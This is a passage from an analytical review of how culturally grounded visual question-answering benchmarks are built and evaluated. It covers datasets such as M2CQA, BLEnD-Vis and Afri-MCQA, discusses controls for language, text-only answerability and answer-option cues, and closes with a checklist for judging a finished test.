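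Encyclopedias and exams have few pictures of ordinary streets and kitchens, but a web search can find more. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) built M2CQA from pictures of 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They followed the search method of EverydayMMQA (Alam and colleagues, 2025), which starts with a list of visual categories and turns each one into country-specific searches.

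M2CQA has 12 broad categories, including food, clothing, religion and transport. The team adjusted the search queries by hand, for example by adding local terms, and ran them through Google's image search. They kept only openly licensed pictures, limited the number per country and category, and removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures. This kind of search finds what is associated with a country online, which may not be what people there see every day.

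GPT-4.1 then wrote a multiple-choice question about each picture. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer the questions without the pictures, and the team dropped those that both got right. GPT-4.1 turned each remaining question into one true statement and two false ones. For a photograph of an Arabian dagger, the true statement calls it a traditional khanjar, while the false ones call it a ceremonial sword for dances and a hunting knife. The finished set has 9,990 such items.

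A model that agrees with everything would accept every true statement, so the team calculated how often a model that accepts the true one also accepts a false one:

rate = (*A* − *B*)/*A*

Here *A* is the share of items on which the model accepts the true statement, and *B* is the share on which it also rejects both false ones. AIN, a model made for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in Arabic dialect but had a rate of 0.79, so it got only about 20% of items entirely right. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% in standard Arabic with a rate of 0.30, so it got about 65% entirely right.

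The rate was higher in standard Arabic than in English, and higher still in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. Mousi and colleagues suggest that models are less certain in these varieties and so mistakenly accept plausible alternatives. Translation may also contribute, because the questions were machine-translated from English. So although M2CQA uses local pictures, it can still contain the same translation artifacts as a fully translated test.

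People checked 15% of the items. Two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether the picture supported a statement, and a third decided the other cases. Mousi and colleagues attribute the disagreements mostly to fine distinctions and cultural ambiguity. Still, if people often disagree about a statement, a model's "mistake" on it is weak evidence about the model.

### Generating the pictures

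Openly licensed photographs of some things are hard to find, especially from places such as North Korea. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures instead. Its facts come from BLEnD, an earlier text-only dataset of everyday knowledge with answers from 16 regions, including Assam, West Java and both Koreas.

GPT-4o selected 313 question templates whose answers can appear in a picture, such as foods. Google's image generator then made a picture for each answer and region, 4,916 in all. For example, if people in one region had named rice pudding as a typical dessert, the generator would draw it as people there might serve it, and the question would ask which of four regions "this food" is from. The test also has versions of the same question without a picture, and all of them are in English.

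To check whether generated pictures are a fair substitute, the team also tested models on real photographs chosen by people. The scores differed by 1.7%. Three people judged a sample of 500 generated pictures, using search engines to look up things they did not recognise.

This is reassuring about the average, but less so about individual regions. On the picture questions, models averaged 82.2% for China and 80.9% for the United States, but 55.5% for North Korea and 53.3% for Algeria. The models may know less about Algeria, but the image generator may also draw Algerian things so badly that a model familiar with the real ones cannot recognise them. An Algerian is more likely to notice bad drawings than a reviewer with a search engine.

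The pictures can also make a question too easy. GPT-4o scored 63.4% when the question named the thing in words and 92.0% when it was given the picture. Tan and colleagues think pictures supply cultural cues that text lacks. The team gave the image generator the name of the region, so the generator may have added such cues to the background, as the image editors that Khanuja and colleagues tested did when they put Mount Fuji into pictures for Japan. Real photographs have backgrounds too, so the similar scores do not show whether models recognise the object or its surroundings.

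### Cost, coverage and what models have already seen

| Source | Example | Size | Main work that people did | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | CulturalGround | 20.8 million questions after filtering | Chose properties and designed templates | Poorly documented countries, social customs |
| English Wikipedia | WorldCuisines | 2,414 dishes, 1.15 million questions | Described dishes, translated templates | Dishes without an English page |
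| Exam papers | Kaleidoscope | 20,911 questions | Found and checked papers | Everyday life |
| Web search | M2CQA | 9,990 items | Refined searches, screened pictures, checked 15% of items | Things that websites rarely show |
| Generated pictures | BLEnD-Vis | 4,916 pictures | Corrected templates, checked 500 pictures | Things that the generator draws badly |

CulturalGround has about a thousand times as many questions as Kaleidoscope because nobody had to find or read each one. That scale is useful for training, but a test needs far fewer questions, and a team with a fixed budget would do better to have people check 1,000 encyclopedia-derived items closely than to publish a million unread ones. Exam papers need the most human work per question, but their wording and answers are probably the most reliable because the questions have already been used to test real people.

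Model developers can also use all these sources. Models usually train on Wikipedia, and their training data may include an exam paper together with its answers. A newly generated picture can't have been in an older model's training data, though the fact behind it may have been. Web pictures are an intermediate case, because a model may have trained on the picture but not on the new question.

Nikandrou and colleagues measured how far knowledge of an article helps with pictures. They asked models to describe a concept from its name alone, and then to name it in a photograph. They also asked factual questions in two forms, such as where people play "the nadaswaram" at weddings, and the same question about "this wind instrument" with a picture. These are some of the scores, in percent:

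| Model | Describing the concept from its name | Factual questions that name it | Naming it in a picture | The same questions with a picture instead of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9 | 38.9 | 25.7 | 20.1 |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine out of ten concepts but could name fewer than half of them from pictures. Larger models improved more at describing concepts than at recognising them. A question based on a famous article can therefore still be hard if it doesn't name the concept and the model hasn't seen the photograph.

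The second condition is becoming harder to meet with Wikimedia Commons, the source of most of PoVisLE's pictures and all of WorldCuisines'. CulturalGround pairs nearly 2.9 million pictures, mostly from Commons, with questions and answers about them, and any developer can train on it.

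## Problems with locally sourced benchmarks and how to control for them

A benchmark made from local material avoids questions about objects that may be unfamiliar to Tamil speakers, such as fire hydrants, but it has problems that a direct translation avoids. Its questions differ from place to place, which makes scores hard to compare across places. It can also repeat patterns from the English benchmarks it was meant to replace. Benchmark makers can check for most of these problems, though few have run every check.

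### Comparing scores from different places

CVQA has 39 sets of questions, each written by different people. If a model scores 60% on one set and 40% on another, it may know less about the second place, or the second set may be harder. Contributors from some regions tended to ask simple "what is" questions, while others asked for deeper cultural knowledge, so Romero and colleagues write that comparisons across countries or languages "might not always be fair". CVQA also has no English-centred set to use as a reference point.

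Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the problem that one country's questions may be harder than another's. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o beat InternVL 1.5 on CulturalVQA's Ethiopian questions but lost to it on the American ones.

Comparing scores across places requires knowing how well local people do on each set. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored 43.3% for Nigeria and 46.4% for Rwanda, while local people agreed with one another 62% of the time in Nigeria and 56% in Rwanda. Dividing GPT-4o's scores by these agreement rates puts it at 70% of the local level in Nigeria and 83% in Rwanda, a wider gap than in the raw scores. The human score should come from people who did not write the questions, since the writers already know the intended answers.

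### Separating language from knowledge

When a model fails a question in Igbo about an Igbo custom, it may not know the custom or it may not understand Igbo. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Afri-MCQA*, a test of about 7,500 questions in 15 languages from 12 African countries, or roughly 500 per language. CVQA covers only five African languages.

The team hired the question writers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Writers had to speak fluent English, have experience of similar work and live in a country where people speak the language. Each wrote 50 trial questions and received feedback, and those who passed wrote another 450. An experienced native speaker of each language reviewed everything, and then the project team made a final check. As in CVQA, the writers supplied their own photographs where they could and otherwise used freely licensed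 ones.

Every question is in both the African language and English, and the writers recorded most of them aloud in both. Many African languages are mainly spoken, and their speakers often learn to read in a different language, so many users would not type their questions to a model.

The team also ran two text-only tests in the same languages that need no knowledge of local life. AfriXNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU asks general-knowledge questions. These are the scores in percent, with "African" standing for the average over the African languages:

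| Model | AfriXNLI, English | AfriXNLI, African | AfriMMLU, English | AfriMMLU, African | Afri-MCQA, English | Afri-MCQA, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 80.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 35.7 | 51.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1 | 34.3 | 73.8 | 36.1 | 49.8 | 31.3 |
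| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 65.7 | 36.7 | 65.8 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 31.0 |

The Qwen models scored close to 33% on AfriXNLI in the African languages, which is the rate expected from guessing among its three possible answers. Their low scores on the African-language version of Afri-MCQA are therefore almost no evidence of what they know about Africa. Gemini lost only 2.4 points on Afri-MCQA when the language of the questions changed, so language cannot explain most of its errors.

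Tonja and colleagues conclude that language is the dominant limitation, because the models' scores fell further on the language tests (up to 47 points) than on Afri-MCQA (2 to 20). The comparison is unfair because a model that scores 50% in English on a test with four options can lose only about 25 points before it reaches the guessing rate, while one that scores 81% on AfriXNLI can lose almost 48. The drop on Afri-MCQA also measures the effect of language on cultural questions, not a lack of cultural knowledge. That lack would show up in the English scores, where even Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which lost 18 points when the language changed, got half of the questions wrong.

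The English errors are not all cultural either, since some come from misread pictures and unclear questions, which Afri-MCQA does not control for. The team compares English scores on AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA and infers that the open models have general knowledge but lack knowledge of Africa. The gap is 24 points for the larger Qwen model but 2 points for the smaller Gemma model. It is 15 points for Gemini, which the team thinks has learned more about African culture. AfriMMLU has no pictures and covers different subjects, so the gap has several causes.

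Test makers could ask plain questions in both languages about the same photographs, such as how many people are in them. A model that fails these cannot read the pictures or the language well enough for its cultural score to mean much. Test makers could also ask for the same fact twice, once naming the thing and once showing a picture instead, as Tan and colleagues did in BLEnD-Vis. This would separate knowing about a thing from recognising it.

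The team also checked whether models do well on Afri-MCQA in the same languages as on AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU. For three of the five models, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU scores were strongly correlated across languages, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.88. The correlations between Afri-MCQA and the other two tests ranged from −0.39 to 0.64, and none was statistically significant. This is consistent with Afri-MCQA measuring something besides language skill, but judging from the published significance levels, each comparison covered only nine or ten languages, too few to detect a moderate correlation.

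Uneven writing could also hide a correlation. The paper lists one annotator per language, so a difference between two languages may reflect a difference between two writers.

The control test results were clearer for the spoken questions. The team asked the models to name the language of a recording and to transcribe it. Gemini named the language almost every time, but the Qwen models did so only 2% to 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the 15 languages. The open models got at least 85 words wrong for every 100 words spoken. Models that cannot make out the words would be expected to score near zero on spoken questions without answer options, whatever they know about the subject.

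Small changes to the prompt can also affect scores. The main results come from prompts that named the country. In CVQA this made little difference, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.6% with the country named and 48.3% without it. On the Zulu part of Afri-MCQA, however, Gemini scored 67.4% in English and 61.9% in Zulu with the country named, and 88.8% and 40.0% without it. The gap between the two languages was therefore 5.5 points with one prompt and 48.8 with the other. With 528 questions, chance cannot explain this difference, and a fault in one of the runs is more likely than a cultural cause. Researchers should read the model's answers before drawing conclusions from such a result.

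### Questions that need no picture

A question about local life can fail to test whether a model understands the picture. For example, if a photograph shows injera and the question is which grain Ethiopians use for this sour flatbread, a model can answer "teff" from the words alone. That answer demonstrates some knowledge of Ethiopian food, but not the ability to recognise injera in a photograph.

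To find questions that models can answer without seeing the pictures, researchers can run the test without them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this text-only check in *Mirage* on four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using six widely used picture and video tests. Three of the tests were medical and three general, and none was about culture. Without the pictures, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them, and 60% to 99% on individual tests.

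The ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts lucky guesses. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with pictures would keep 71% of that score by tossing a coin. A fairer ratio removes the guessing rate from both scores:

share kept = (score without pictures − guessing rate) / (score with pictures − guessing rate)

Applied to scores from the Japanese test JMMMU and the Polish test PoVisLE, the two ratios give:

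| Questions | Score with pictures | Score without | Guessing rate | Simple ratio | Ratio corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMMMU, translated (GPT-4o) | 51.8 | 40.3 | 24.6 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| JMMMU, new Japanese (GPT-4o) | 66.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| PoVisLE (best model) | 71.5 | 31.8 | 16.8 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Without the images, the models kept about a quarter of their original performance on both locally written sets, compared with more than half on the translated questions.

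The result of this check depends on whether the tester tells the model that the picture is missing. Testers usually do, and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending GPT-5.1 the question alone, with no warning. The model scored higher without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the test from which JMMMU was made, and lower in only five. Unwarned models often describe a picture that isn't there and reason from it. They did so more than 60% of the time on questions the team wrote to test for this. The team thinks that a warned model becomes more cautious and stops using subtle cues in the wording. A tester who always gives the warning will therefore miss some faulty questions.

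Such cues can be strong. The team trained a small text-only model on public questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 points on average, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. Cultural tests are too small for this kind of training, but one person's habits can also leave a pattern when they write 500 questions. Afri-MCQA's reviewers had to make sure that each question's options were similar in length and grammar, which removes some of the most obvious patterns.

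To deal with faulty questions, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests and changed the models' ranking on two.

The method deletes too many sound questions to suit a small cultural test. It removes any question that at least one of three models answers correctly. In two of the three tests, each question has five options, so models guessing at random would cause 49% of the questions to be deleted. With four options, as in CVQA, the figure is 58%, so only 84 questions in a set of 200 would remain even if none were flawed. Deletion also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on a microscopy test where random guessing would score 20%.

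A better check is to ask each question several times without its picture, shuffling the options each time, and to flag only the questions that a model always gets right. With four options and three rounds, random guessing would still get 1 question in 64 flagged, or about three in a set of 200. The writers can then reword the flagged questions, for example by changing "injera" to "this bread", as PoVisLE did after its own text-only check.

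### Answers that the options give away

A model can also find the right option by ruling out the others, which may be why LLaVA-1.5's score on CVQA fell from 49.6% to 30% when the prompt left out the options. For the 30% score, Romero and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to reply with each of the four options and counted the most likely one as its answer, instead of letting it write freely. Guessing would still score 25%, so the model was barely better than chance. Some of the fall may come from this scoring method, since a long phrase usually gets a lower probability than a short one, whether or not it is correct.

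Tonja and colleagues had models write their own answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether these matched the key. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | English, four options | English, written answer | African languages, four options | African languages, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 37.8 | 76.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 19.1 | 43.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 2.7 |

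Gemini lost half of its score. Written answers also have a weakness, because a judge given only one correct answer may reject another. The team therefore had bilingual speakers mark 50 answers per language in eight of the languages, accepting valid alternatives, and found the same trends.

Asking for written answers can also expose a faulty set of questions. Among the 15 English sets, Gemma 3 12B scored highest on the questions about Lesotho (74.5%) and lowest on those about Malawi (47.9%) when it was given answer options. Without the options, it scored 11.3% on Lesotho, its second-lowest result, and 15.2% on Malawi. All four Gemma models, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, scored between 74.4% and 74.7% on the Lesotho questions with options, although they differed on most other sets. They were probably all responding to the same clue in the options.

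A more obvious problem with Afri-MCQA's recordings is that the guidelines require the writers to read out the correct option first. Anyone who reuses the recordings has to change the order of the options, or a model that always picks the first one will get every question right.

### Categories inherited from English tests

Contributors to CVQA chose their own pictures, but each picture had to fit one of ten categories. Romero and colleagues took seven categories, including vehicles, brands and sports, from OK-VQA, an English benchmark whose questions require knowledge from outside the picture. They split another OK-VQA category into two, one for geography and landmarks and one for tradition and history, and added a tenth for public figures and pop culture. They wrote the instructions for all 39 teams in English.

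Tonja and colleagues used the same ten categories for Afri-MCQA and followed CVQA's instructions on question templates and wrong answer options. So this English list of categories has shaped what people photograph in Eritrea. Religion, greetings and family relations, for example, have no category of their own.

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, object that OK-VQA was designed for general questions about pictures, not cultural ones. They examined 35 papers on images and culture and found that many did not base their categories on any theory of culture. To show what such a theory could add, they compared CVQA's questions about a Philippine rice cake with a list of features that scholars of material culture look for in objects. CVQA's questions cover the cake's name and when people sell it. Yadav and colleagues suggest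 also asking who usually makes or eats it, whether it has religious significance, and whether people make it at home or buy it from a stall.

Some of their suggestions would make poor test items. "What color is the main food item in the image?" needs no knowledge of the Philippines, and a question about who typically eats a dish may have no single answer. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much the borrowed categories change models' scores. Shared categories are also useful because they let readers compare what two tests cover.

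Test makers can fix this with little effort by asking contributors to list what matters in their daily lives before showing them any categories, much as MaRVL's makers asked native speakers to name the concepts. Yadav and colleagues recommend going further with Photovoice, a research method in which members of a community take the pictures and explain what they mean.

### The objection from anthropology

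Some critics think the problem is the idea of testing culture with a fixed set of answers. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined a selection of benchmarks related to culture, most of them text-based. They write that anthropologists understand culture as something people practise, argue about and change, while most benchmarks treat it as a list of facts or a set of survey answers. They describe six recurring faults and mark in a table which benchmarks have each one. They count 20 benchmarks, but the table has 21 rows.

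| Fault | Benchmarks marked | Closest parallel in picture tests |
|---|---|---|
| Material from websites with mostly Western, urban users | 20 | Pictures from English-language pages in CulturalVQA |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | One listed writer per language in Afri-MCQA |
| Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 | None |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 | One set per country in CulturalVQA |
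| The majority answer treated as everyone's view | 6 | A single correct option per question |
| Questions without their social setting | 4 | Questions about an object, without the occasion for its use |

The parallels in the last column extend the argument of AlKhamissi and colleagues. They set aside CVQA, CulturalVQA and WorldCuisines because they think picture tests need a different analysis, although their table includes M5, a benchmark for vision-language models. Their counts are also rough, because the table includes CoCo-LM, a method for training language models, and fails to mark two benchmarks that the text criticises for ignoring context.

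The objection to treating countries as cultural units is the easiest to test. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compares answers to questions about everyday life from five regions of India. All five regions gave the same answer to 52 of the 132 questions that they all answered, or 39%. Agreement was highest on traffic and transport, and very low on food and on festivals and rituals, the subjects that makers of image benchmarks favor most. A question about "the" Indian wedding dish may therefore have several correct answers. Still, the two regions that agreed least, the South and the East, gave the same answer 60% of the time. Country is thus a crude but still informative unit, and AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that it can stay as one layer among several.

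Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, begin with what researchers admit about their own work. In 57 papers on culture and language technology, 36% used nationality to mark the boundaries of a culture, and 28% conceded that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. Another 12% regretted that their data could not change as the culture does. Zhou and colleagues then argue that datasets of cultural facts collected from online discussions can contain only stereotypes. They use an example from American English:

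1. Many people in the Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop" where other Americans say "soda". Using the word is a sign that the speaker may be a Midwesterner.
2. Other people notice this, and "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of common knowledge in its own right.
3. A program that collects facts about Midwesterners from the web finds statements of the second kind. It records what people say about Midwesterners, and it misses any habit that nobody has thought worth mentioning.
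4. The saying can outlive the habit. People still describe a "real" Pittsburgher in terms that come from the city's industrial, working-class past, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

The argument applies directly to CulturalVQA, whose pictures came from the web pages behind a collection of such statements. It applies less to CVQA, where contributors could photograph whatever was on the street. But the instructions push contributors in the same direction. Afri-MCQA's reviewers had to reject "generic images that could be from anywhere", which favours festival costumes over everyday clothes such as jeans. They also had to include both modern and traditional life, which only partly corrects for this.

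### Whether a partial measure is still useful

Romero and colleagues concede in response to this kind of criticism that their proxy by no means captures every nuance of a culture. Zhou and colleagues say their argument clarifies what such datasets contain and does not dismiss their usefulness.

The reply holds up well for low scores. A model that cannot name a dish is unlikely to give the right answer about who cooks it for a funeral. If local people agree on the answers and the model fails in both English and the local language, it either lacks knowledge of the thing pictured or has that knowledge but cannot recognise the thing in the image. Either problem will matter to users, and finding it does not require the evidence critics prefer, such as long observation of how people use a model.

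The critics are right that a high score doesn't show that a model understands Ghanaian culture. A model could learn the names of 500 Ghanaian objects and still offend a Ghanaian user, and neither CVQA nor Afri-MCQA would detect this. The critics are less convincing about what should replace the tests. All three of their papers are position papers that neither introduce a new test nor measure how models do under the proposed approach, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether better benchmarks lead to better products.

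Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers narrow the claim by focusing on localisation, which means adapting one product to a known group of users. Developers would name the product and its users before deciding what to test. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. The makers of a recipe app in Kerala could test it on dishes that people there cook and photograph, without having to define Indian culture.

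Most test makers resolve disagreement about an answer or throw the question out. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording the disagreement, along with the reasons people give. A picture test could have people from several regions answer each question, then report one score for the answers they share and separate scores by region for the rest. The Nigerian drum question in CulturalVQA, which received Yoruba and Igbo names, would then count as two regional questions instead of one unreliable national one.

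### A checklist for a finished test

1. Find out how many people wrote each part and where they live. If one person wrote it, another writer might have produced a much easier or harder set.
2. See where the categories came from, and whether contributors could add to them.
3. Look for a score from local people who did not write the questions. Without one, do not compare places.
4. Check that the questions exist in English as well as the local language, and compare a model's two scores on the same questions.
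5. Look for a plain language test in the same languages. If a model is close to guessing on that, ignore its cultural score in the local language.
6. Ask for text-only scores, preferably from runs that did not tell the model that the picture was missing, and subtract the guessing rate.
7. Ask for scores without answer options. If the order of models or places changes a lot, inspect the options.
8. Work out the standard error for each part. With 200 questions, two models need to be about 10 points apart.
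9. Check the order of the options and the exact prompt, including whether it named the country.
10. Compare the claim with the questions. A test of dishes and landmarks supports a claim about dishes and landmarks.
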